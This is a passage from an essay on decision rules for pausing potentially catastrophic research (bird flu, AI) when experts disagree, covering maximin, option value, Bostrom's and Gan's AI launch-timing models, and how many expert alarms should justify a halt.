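*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) describes another permissive rule, Isaac Levi's E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best on at least one probability in the set. It gives the same results as maximality when there are only two options, but the rules can differ when there is a third. Suppose the researchers could run a trial with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the risk, worth +0.09 on the 0.1% estimate, −0.1 on the 2% estimate and −2.9 on the 30% estimate. Full-scale research is best on the first estimate and pausing is best on the other two, so E-admissibility excludes the trial. Maximality permits it, because neither full-scale research nor pausing is better than the trial on all three estimates. A government that wants a compromise between divided experts could therefore defend such a trial under maximality but not under E-admissibility.

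Rules that all seem precautionary can also conflict. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a lake appears to be dying and scientists disagree about adding iron acetate. Some think it will save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and others think the lake will die whatever anyone does. The death of the lake is valued at −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water at −5. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst result is then −12 rather than −17. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because the maximum regret is then 5 rather than 7. Hansson thinks the first choice is the precautionary one, while others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

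### When new information creates disagreement

One combination of these rules looks a lot like the disagreement standard. Officials do what the experts favour when the experts are unanimous, and otherwise follow the most pessimistic one. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) notes that Gilboa, Schmeidler and two colleagues derived this combination from axioms about rational choice, but that it can be inconsistent over time if the experts expect to learn something.

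Suppose two experts think a sample is equally likely to be type X or type Y. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at 1.8% if it is X and zero if it is Y, and the second says the reverse. Both therefore put the overall risk at 0.9%, just below the break-even point, and agree that the research should go ahead. Tomorrow a test will identify the sample. Whatever the result, one expert will then put the risk at 1.8% and the other at zero, and officials who follow the more pessimistic expert will stop the research. These officials must approve the research today even if they know they will stop it tomorrow.

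The disagreement standard has the same problem, since either test result will cause a new disagreement. The 2020 paper's solution is to enlarge the set of probabilities to include combinations of the experts' views. In the example, someone could accept the first expert's view about X and the second's about Y, which gives an overall risk of 1.8%. If officials include that probability, the most cautious rule stops the research today as well. This makes them consistent, but only because they act on an estimate that neither expert holds.

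### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

Hardly anyone defends maximin as a rule for all decisions. Stephen Gardiner (2006), building on work by the political philosopher John Rawls, defended it only for special circumstances. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, reproduces Gardiner's main example. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely any of these outcomes is, you should choose B. Gardiner recommends maximin when four conditions hold:

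- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees;
- the options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes they fear are realistic.

Disagreement among experts is evidence for the first condition, that the danger is hard to estimate, but it isn't proof, since one side might have a reliable estimate. The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had such a strong calculation that the danger would not have been hard to estimate even if someone had dissented. The condition fits bird flu experiments much better, because the two sides' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a million. It also fits AI, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case against extinction forecasts supports this, even though they oppose restricting AI development.

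Research that could cause extinction clearly meets the third condition. The fourth excludes far-fetched dangers but doesn't specify how plausible a danger has to be. Price argues that AI is not a borderline case, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Sunstein objects that preventing every worst case from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety, which most people care about a great deal. A defender can reply that no gain could make up for some outcomes, but someone who believed that would have to refuse any realistic risk of extinction, however small and well understood.

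A short pause meets Gardiner's second condition more easily than a long ban, because most of the benefits would still arrive later. Mirror bacteria may fit the conditions best, because the world would lose little by never making them and the worst case is terrible. But the experts who warned about mirror bacteria agreed about the danger. Disagreement helps to meet only one of the four conditions, so on this view it is not a sufficient reason to stop.

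Sunstein also raises the objection that a rule with these conditions is trivial, since people should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe if they lose almost nothing by doing so. The interesting cases are those where precaution requires giving up a lot, and in some of them following maximin would be a mistake. Suppose a technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody can say how likely either is. A regulator following maximin would ban it. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people would give up to avoid it. People can often answer these questions roughly without probabilities. Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable for dangers like those of AI, where the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

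Economists have often objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would use maximin. Sunstein answers that the objection assumes people know the probabilities, but admits that it has some force when they know the risk lies within a narrow range of small values. Maximin expected value avoids this problem. If everyone agreed that the risk was between 0.02% and 0.05%, going ahead would have an expected value of at least +0.95, so the research would proceed even though its worst possible outcome was extinction.

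### Disliking ignorance and disliking risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons for paying special attention to the worst case. The first is ambiguity aversion, which means giving extra weight to the more pessimistic probabilities when the right one is unknown. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on drawing a blue ball from an urn with 125 blue and 125 green balls than from one with 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak, 2023) gives disagreement among weather forecasters as an example of a source of this uncertainty. The second reason is risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known.

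Buchak measures risk avoidance with a function that changes how much weight an outcome gets. In a simple version, the weight of doing better than the worst case is the square of its probability. Suppose all ten experts on the panel agreed on a 0.8% chance of extinction. Research that succeeds is worth 100 more than research that ends in catastrophe, so the ordinary expected value is

−99 + 100 × 0.992 = +0.2

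and the risk-weighted value is

−99 + 100 × 0.992² ≈ −0.59

A risk-avoidant official would stop the research even though the experts agreed exactly. Risk avoidance lowers the break-even probability from 1% to about 0.5%, but it is still a single threshold. An official who hears different estimates has to combine them into one number before applying the threshold, so the disagreement affects the decision only through that number.

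Of the two, therefore, only ambiguity aversion makes disagreement itself a reason to stop. Whether it should is doubtful. Under maximin expected value, research goes ahead if everyone agrees on a 0.9% risk but stops if half the experts say 0.01% and half say 1.1%. The average risk in the second case is about 0.56%, so the rule stops the research that is probably safer. Supporters can answer that an average means little when nobody knows which group is right. But in that case it seems more natural to assume that each group is equally likely to be right than to treat the pessimists as certainly right.

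In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it correctly identifies the ethical facts the principle's supporters care about. Buchak's work on climate change adds a rule for imposing risks on other people. Reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, so if you don't know someone's attitude to risk, you should not take a risk for them unless every reasonable person would take it. If research endangers everyone, this rule could justify halting it over a fairly small risk, even if the halt meant giving up a lot.

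That argument also begins from a disagreement, but this one is among members of the public about how cautious to be, and it would remain even if all the experts gave the same estimate of the risk. The argument takes into account the benefits a halt would sacrifice, and a large enough benefit can outweigh the danger even for a very cautious person.

### Stopping can be dangerous too

The philosopher Neil Manson and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have both argued that a strong precautionary principle undermines itself. A precaution can itself have a catastrophic result. If people abandon virus research, they might be unprepared for a natural pandemic, and if they stop developing AI, they might lose a technology that could have prevented another disaster. A rule that forbids anything with a possible catastrophic outcome would therefore forbid both the research and the pause.

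Defenders reply that this objection is a caricature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions of the principle apply only to severe and plausible dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are usually far from equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires any version to be consistent, meaning it never recommends against its own precautions. If a weak standard of evidence would forbid both the research and the pause, officials should raise the standard until it no longer forbids both. Steel also reviewed alleged cases of excessive precaution and found that often no regulation had followed, or only a minor one, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin.

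The objection affects some rules more than others. Suppose one expert on the panel thinks there is a 1% chance that pausing would itself lead to extinction, because the research would have prevented it. The worst outcome is now −99 for both options, so applying maximin to outcomes alone gives a tie. Maximin expected value still favors pausing, because the lowest expected value of pausing is −0.99, compared with −29 for continuing. If the expert put the danger of pausing at 40%, its lowest expected value would be −39.6 and the research would go ahead.

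This avoids paralysis, but it makes the decision depend on which side has the more alarming expert, so each side has an incentive to find one.

The objection is more serious for the disagreement standard. If experts disagree about whether research could cause extinction, the standard requires a pause. If they also disagree about whether the pause could cause extinction, the same reasoning forbids the pause. A supporter of the standard has to explain why research should face a heavier burden than a pause. One possible reason is that researchers would create a new danger, while a pause would only leave people exposed to dangers they already face. That reason depends on a moral claim about doing and allowing harm, which expert disagreement does not establish.

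### Is the principle incoherent?

Peterson's proof, published in 2006, is a different kind of objection. It concerns a deliberately weak form of the principle. If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely, people should prefer the safer option. Peterson showed that nobody can combine this with three other conditions:

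- people can rank all their options consistently;
- they never prefer an option to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens;
- if a worse nonfatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

Since the three conditions seemed reasonable to Peterson, the precautionary principle had to go.

Boyer-Kassem replies, first, that the proof assumes people can list every possible outcome, whereas many supporters think the principle matters most when people cannot. Nobody foresaw, for example, that the chemicals in refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Second, the last of the three conditions allows people to accept a greater chance of death in exchange for a greater benefit. Supporters of the principle reject such trades from the start, so it is unsurprising that the principle conflicts with this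 condition.

The third reply is that Peterson's version compares options only by their most likely fatal outcome. Suppose a repair team can fix a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. The first method could kill the team in only one kind of accident, which has a 10% chance of happening. The second could kill them in five kinds of accident, each with a 5% chance, and no two can happen together. The second method is more dangerous, with a 25% total chance of killing the team, but Peterson's version favours it because 5% is less than 10%.

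*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes adding a weighted residual category for outcomes that nobody has listed. The rule favors pausing if the category's weight, times how much worse the risky option would be there, exceeds that option's advantage in all the known cases. Under this rule, one of the panel's optimists, for whom going ahead is worth +0.9, should still pause if they give unlisted outcomes a weight of 2% and think going ahead would be at least 50 units worse than pausing in those outcomes. This argument depends on most surprises being bad, not on experts disagreeing.

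Stewart answers most of Boyer-Kassem's objections with a stronger proof. It does not assume that people can rank all their options or say which of any two events is more likely, and the list of outcomes can be provisional. It combines the different ways of reaching the same catastrophe, so the repair example does not count against it. It also needs only one case in which someone would accept a higher risk of catastrophe for a better chance of a benefit. For example, two research plans could each produce a cure, no result or human extinction, with the second clearly more likely to cause extinction but also much more likely to produce the cure. Anyone who would accept the second plan contradicts the precautionary rule.

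A defender can consistently deny that any such trade is acceptable, but then no benefit, however large or likely, could justify a large enough increase in a non-negligible risk of extinction. Some people may accept this. The proof does not undermine maximin expected value, which permits trades between benefits and risks as long as they are good enough under the worst probability. When there is only one probability, it gives the same answer as ordinary expected value.

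Stewart suggests that people who want both trade-offs and precaution could apply one and then the other. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches put precaution first, so people consider other benefits only after avoiding catastrophe. This would stop the research even if all ten experts on the panel agreed that the risk was 0.1%. Stewart prefers the reverse order, in which people keep only the options that are best on at least one probability, and then use maximin expected value to choose among them.

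With Stewart's order, precaution applies only when experts disagree about whether the risk is above the break-even line. If they agree, only one option survives the first step. If they disagree, going ahead and pausing both survive, and precaution stops the research. But when pausing is worth 0 on every estimate, the result is always the same as under maximin expected value alone, so a single qualified expert who puts the risk above 1% can still stop the research.

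## When is waiting worth what it costs?

When a pause ends, people decide again, and by then they may know more. In the 1970s economists worked out what that chance to learn is worth, using examples unrelated to extinction. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is about whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) is about whether to build a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If the government waits, it can still build the road later, but it can't bring back the forests once they are destroyed.

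Suppose the road is worth 10, and the forest is equally likely to be worth nothing or 18, which averages 9. Building now is worth 10 − 9 = 1, so it seems better than leaving the forest alone. But suppose a survey that costs 1 would reveal the forest's true value. The government could then build the road only if the forest turned out to be worthless, for an expected value of

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 4

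Before subtracting its cost, the survey raises the expected value from 1 to 5, so the option value of keeping the choice open is 4. If nobody could learn anything more, the road would be worth building at any value above 9, but with the survey available, it has to be worth more than 16 to justify building at once. The benefit required to justify an irreversible step should therefore be higher when more information is expected.

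This argument holds even for people with no special dislike of risk or ignorance. Henry proved that even a government indifferent to risk will take irreversible steps too often if it replaces uncertain values with their averages. But the argument does require a real prospect of learning. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three ingredients: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information. Expert disagreement is evidence of uncertainty, and extinction is irreversible, but someone who wants a pause still has to show that people will learn something during it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the rule that an irreversible investment should go ahead only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

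### What the panel would have to learn

The geometric mean puts the hypothetical panel's combined risk at 0.45%, which makes going ahead worth 0.55. Suppose the researchers could first pause, at a cost of 0.1, to study the danger. If the research really would cause extinction, the study has a probability d of revealing it, and the researchers then abandon the work. Assume that the study never raises a false alarm. Catching a real danger changes the outcome from −99 to 0, so pausing is worth

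0.55 + 0.0045 × 99 × d − 0.1

This is more than 0.55 when d, the study's chance of catching a real danger, is greater than 0.1 ÷ 0.4455, or about 22%. Above that threshold, the pause is justified, even though the researchers should otherwise go ahead.

If d is zero, pausing is worth 0.45, and the researchers have lost 0.1 without gaining anything. A pause can also be worthwhile if it makes the research safer, for example through better containment. But a pause that produces no new knowledge and doesn't make the research safer fails the test, however much the experts disagree.

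The required quality of the study depends on the combined risk.

| Combined risk | Best choice without a study | Chance of catching a real danger that justifies a pause for study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (median) | Go ahead | Even 100% is not quite enough |
| 0.45% (geometric mean) | Go ahead | 22% |
| 3.66% (plain average) | Stop for good | 76% |

At a risk of 3.66%, the researchers would give up the work without a study. A study can change that decision only if a clean result would lower the risk below the break-even probability of 1%. If the study catches only half of real dangers, the risk after a clean result would still be about 1.9%.

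False alarms make a pause harder to justify. If the study wrongly flagged safe research as dangerous 10% of the time, the 22% in the table would rise to about 45%, and about 98% of the study's alarms would be false.

Disagreement can increase the value of waiting if there is a way to settle it. Suppose one of the ten experts is right and nobody knows which. The risk to use is then the plain average of their estimates, and without more information the best choice is to stop, which is worth 0. If an investigation could reveal who was right, the researchers would go ahead in the six cases out of ten where the risk is only 0.1%, so the investigation would be worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If all ten experts had said 3.66%, it would be worth nothing, because the researchers would learn nothing new. This is probably the best argument for treating disagreement as a reason to pause, but it depends on the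 investigation succeeding, and the worried and sceptical forecasters who argued about AI for eight weeks in 2023 hardly changed their forecasts.

### When better science justifies less caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry dealt with simple choices, such as whether to build a road. With many dangers, though, people can adjust the dose, and the prospect of better science can then be a reason to take more risk now. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich worked out when this happens.

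In their model, people consume an amount c₁ of a possibly toxic product now and c₂ later. A fraction δ of what they consume now stays in the environment, and each unit present later does an unknown amount of damage, x. People choose c₁ to maximise

u(c₁) + the expected value of v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))

where u and v measure well-being in the two periods. Before people choose c₂, scientists report what they have learned about x. Gollier and colleagues compared two societies that face the same risk today but expect different amounts of scientific progress, and asked which should consume less now.

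Better science will let people match their later consumption to the true danger. They will be better off on average, so they have less reason to hold back today. But their later exposure will also depend more on what the scientists find, and prudent people make sacrifices now when the future is less certain. The prospect of better science justifies more caution only if prudence is more than twice as large as risk aversion:

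−v‴ ÷ v″ > 2 × (−v″ ÷ v′)

The marks show how many times v has been differentiated. For a standard utility function, v(c) = c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), prudence is (γ + 1) ÷ c and risk aversion is γ ÷ c, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. When γ is 1, expecting scientists to learn more doesn't change how much people should consume now. When γ is higher, they should consume more now.

Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can say with confidence which way the effect goes. The condition also doesn't always guarantee more caution, though it does for the family of utility functions that includes this one, for small risks, and for damage that can take only two values.

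Irreversibility is a reason for caution. Gollier and colleagues added a rule that nobody can remove the toxic product faster than it decays, and calculated an example. With γ at 0.5, the best forecast they considered reduced consumption today from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 with the rule. With γ at 2, the two effects conflicted, and better information could either raise or lower consumption. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists generally recognised, but that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

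An experiment that either kills everyone or doesn't is more like the road than the toxic product, so the panel's calculations still apply. AI development is partly a matter of dose, because companies choose how fast to scale up their systems. That could be a reason to move quickly now and correct course as safety research improves, but people in the model always survive to act on bad news, which would be impossible after extinction.

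### A risky operation

Waiting can also lead to deaths, if the research would have saved people. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building one and playing Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery but will die fairly soon without it. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon might help, but the patient could die first.

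The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

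(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%.

In practice people could launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, while each person has a 1-in-40 chance per year of dying from something else. If the launch comes after t years, life expectancy is

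E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

where m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1400. The expression before the plus sign counts the years people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest at

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or at once if this is negative. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

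| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

An early launch makes more sense when safety progress is very slow or very fast. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is little reason to keep waiting. The longest waits make sense when progress is between these extremes. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk, while each person has only a 2.5% chance of dying that year. After nine years, another year would remove only about 2 points, and launching is better than waiting longer.

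People who disagree about the risk can still agree about what to do. In this model, someone who puts the initial risk at 50% should wait if safety research reduces it by more than about 2.3% a year. For someone who puts it at 5%, the threshold is about 37% a year. Both should launch at once if progress is slower than 2.3%, and both should wait if it is faster than 37%. The rate of safety progress matters as much as the size of the risk, but surveys of experts seldom cover it.

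The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year gives the right life expectancy, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population per year. Using 0.8% would roughly double the 9.4-year wait, but that would be too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

According to Bostrom, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best wait, and expecting a much better quality of life shortens it. Safety research may also go fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then be ready to pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. In a version with safety tests, the best plan has no fixed launch date, and developers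 launch soon if the system keeps passing and go on working if it keeps failing. This is option value again, and Bostrom notes that it depends on decision-makers being willing to act on the results.

### Whose lives count

All of these results count only people alive now. Bostrom explicitly chose this restriction and left future generations for later work. In a 2003 paper, he argued that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

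For someone who gives future generations full weight, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that the best time to launch AGI is when another year of safety work would improve the odds of survival by no more than that chance. Suppose the chance is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is then about 38 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's formula gave a wait of 9.4 years and a risk at launch of 19%. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. If the other dangers came to 0.5% a year, for example, the risk at launch would be about 4.5%.

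Even modest concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait. If the risk that everyone dies starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch for people now alive is after about nine years. They would then have a life expectancy of about 774 years and face a 32% risk that everyone dies. If they gave up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future people, they could wait about 22 years and halve the risk.

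Some readers took the 97% figure as a statement of how much risk is acceptable. Bostrom replied that this reading could be highly misleading, because the simple model shows only when launching increases life expectancy and leaves out many other things that matter. The paper also says that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for leaving out future generations. He thinks that by saving them for later work, Bostrom can disown reckless conclusions while still spreading them. Häggström also objects to measuring mainly people's well-being when many of them want things that a longer life can't replace, such as humanity's survival. He especially criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Häggström thinks goes a little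 too far, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. This objection would still apply if every expert gave the same low estimate of the risk.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best stopping time depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the total that growth can add is limited. Two planners who agree exactly on the chance of extinction could therefore still choose very different stopping times. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI reduces deaths as well as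 raising incomes.

### How much safety a pause buys

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger from AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines what a regulator can promise without knowing this. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any stage of AI development by more than a year, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control, which may or may not lead to extinction.

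A laboratory divides its computing power among paying customers, research on stronger AI and safety research. Running the current system and moving to a stronger one are both dangerous. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every later danger by e^(−S).

Gan's numerical scenario takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, 18 months pass between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task, and the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75%. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The laboratory therefore needs its safety knowledge, S, to reach the natural logarithm of 57, or about 4.05. With all its computing power devoted to safety, S would grow by about 0.236 a month,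 so this would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan then describes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path. Because computing power doubles every six months, following that path a year later takes an eighth of the laboratory's capacity instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. At the full assumed productivity, it is 2%. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

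The drop from 75% to 8% partly reflects an assumption that pausing has a large benefit, so it is not independent evidence that pauses work. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project had given the 40% figure for a system of outside safety assessments, which Gan treated as equivalent to a pause. Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys, that assessors can measure the danger, and that the danger ends when the 18-month development stage is complete. Finally, Gan assumes that safety knowledge gained from weaker systems applies fully to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI advanced, this policy would require more productive safety research than in Gan's scenario.

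The 75% figure matters less, because the required levels of productivity did not change when Gan reran the scenario with risks of 25%, 10% and 5% and lowered the ceiling in proportion. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore agree on how productive safety research must be for this kind of pause to work, if each sets the ceiling in proportion to their own estimate of the risk.

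Gan also gives a simple test for whether a short pause reduces the total danger:

m × A > w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the danger still to come, and w is the monthly danger of running the current system. At the start of the scenario, m × A is about 0.119 and w is about 0.002, so a pause is very worthwhile. Near the end, the current system is dangerous to run and there is little danger left to prevent, so a pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the risk after about month 16.

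This favours an early pause, whereas Bostrom favours a late one. The disagreement is mostly about whether researchers learn much more from stronger systems. If safety research became three times as productive over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge faded, the best time for a year-long pause in Gan's scenario would be just after month nine. That pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate one, so waiting would add only 3.1 points.

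When nobody learns anything from safety research, m is zero and a pause usually just adds danger. Gan found one exception, which occurs when computing power keeps growing during an early pause. The laboratory then spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous stages. In the scenario, a year-long pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points under these conditions. This holds only if rapid advances are no more dangerous, step for step, than slow ones, which many people who worry about sudden jumps in AI would deny.

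Governments can also slow a technology down without stopping it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman favour adopting a powerful technology gradually while society is still learning about its harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose 2026 paper Gan summarises, consider regulators who do not know how they will learn about the dangers. They find that a speed limit that changes with the evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee. This approach is as cautious as maximin, but the worst case it guards against is a bad way of learning about the danger, and the regulator can let the technology keep advancing while the evidence comes in.

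## Would the standard stop too much research?

Almost any field has somebody with a doctorate and a university post who thinks its newest project could end in disaster. If one qualified dissenter is enough to stop research, that person can veto everyone else's work, even when it is harmless and its results would be valuable.

Suppose ten experts each judge whether a project is dangerous or safe. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the project is safe, the chance that all ten say so is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a rule that stopped research whenever one expert called it dangerous would stop about 97% of safe projects. Even if each expert were right 99% of the time, the rule would stop about 10% of safe projects with a panel of ten and 63% with a panel of a hundred, so consulting more experts would stop more safe research.

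People who would gain from a pause would have a reason to create expert disagreement. For decades, tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that kept alive doubts about whether smoking causes cancer, because they expected governments to wait for proof before acting. Under the disagreement standard, manufactured doubt would halt research instead of delaying regulation. A company that had fallen behind could fund a scientist who thought its competitor's work might be catastrophic. The competitor would want to keep worried scientists off the review panel or deny that they were experts. Officials would then learn less from expert opinion than they do now.

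Supporters of the standard can reply that only "credible" disagreement counts. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide how many dissenters are enough and how credible they must be.

### How many alarms should be enough?

Economists have a theory of how to act on a set of yes-or-no verdicts. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, consider a decision-maker who consults several experts and wants the highest expected value. Applied to a pause, their theorem is to stop the research if

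Σ xᵢ ln[pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)] + ln[q ÷ (1 − q)] + ln R > 0

Here xᵢ is +1 if expert i raises an alarm and −1 if not, pᵢ is the chance that the expert is right, and q is the chance of danger before consulting anyone. R is how many times worse it is to miss a real danger than to pause needlessly.

The rule is easier to follow in odds. Let q be 1%, so the odds of danger start at 1 to 99. An alarm from an expert who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, and an all-clear divides them by the same amount. After k alarms from ten experts, the odds are

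(1 ÷ 99) × (7/3)^(2k − 10)

Stopping is the better choice when these odds, multiplied by R, come to more than 1.

| Alarms out of ten | Chance that the research is dangerous | Stop if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 474,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 87,000 | 87,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,900 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 1 in 540 | 540 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 6 | 1 in 19 | 18 |

With the values used for the hypothetical panel, +1 for success and −99 for catastrophe, R is 99. Five alarms and five all-clears cancel out and leave the risk exactly at the break-even point, so six alarms are needed for a pause. If R is 10,000, three alarms are enough. One alarm is enough only when a missed danger is nearly 90,000 times as bad as a needless pause.

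For research that might save a million lives or kill eight billion people, R is 8,000, and three alarms should stop it. If the loss also includes Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, R rises to 10 billion, which is past the other end of the table. The research should then stop even if all ten experts call it safe, because the chance that they are all wrong is still too high. Nitzan and Paroush point out that in such cases the decision-maker need not consult the experts. It would take 22 experts, all calling the research safe, to change the decision.

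So a single alarm from a panel of ten should decide whether to pause research only if R is between 87,000 and 474,000. If R is lower, one alarm isn't enough to justify a pause, and if R is higher, a pause is justified even when nobody on the panel objects. Enormous stakes are a reason to demand more proof of safety, but they seldom mean that one person's objection should settle the decision.

When nine members of such a panel report no danger and one raises an alarm, the chance of danger falls from 1% to about 1 in 87,000. An official who stopped the research because of that one alarm would have far less reason to worry than before consulting the panel.

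The size of the panel matters too. When R is 90,000, the research should stop unless the all-clears outnumber the alarms by more than eight. One alarm is enough to stop it on a panel of ten, but a panel of a hundred would need 46. Nitzan and Paroush (1984) likewise found in *Are qualified majority rules special?* that the best majority depends on the group's size, its members' ability and any initial bias towards the status quo. A law that fixed the number or share of dissenters needed to stop research would therefore be wrong for most panels.

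### Unequal, unknown and biased experts

Experts also differ in ability. The formula gives an expert who is right 90% of the time more than five times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, and no weight to one who is right half the time. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule in a more general setting. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) allows each expert's rate of false alarms to differ from their rate of missed dangers.

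That refinement helps with habitual pessimists. Suppose an expert raises the alarm about 95% of dangerous projects but also about 60% of safe ones. An alarm from this person multiplies the odds of danger by only about 1.6, while an all-clear divides them by 8. Someone who would raise the alarm whatever the truth, because a sponsor is paying for it, provides no evidence, and an official who knows this can ignore the alarm. But officials often can't tell, and under a one-alarm rule a paid dissenter has as much power as an honest one.

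Honest experts would also have an incentive to keep quiet. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich study committee members who consider when their own vote will matter. If one alarm stops the research, an expert's alarm makes a difference only when the other nine have all called the work safe. In that case the chance of danger is 1 in 87,000, so if R is 99, a conscientious expert who sees a problem should say nothing. Only experts whose stubbornness or high pay kept them from reasoning this way would use the veto.

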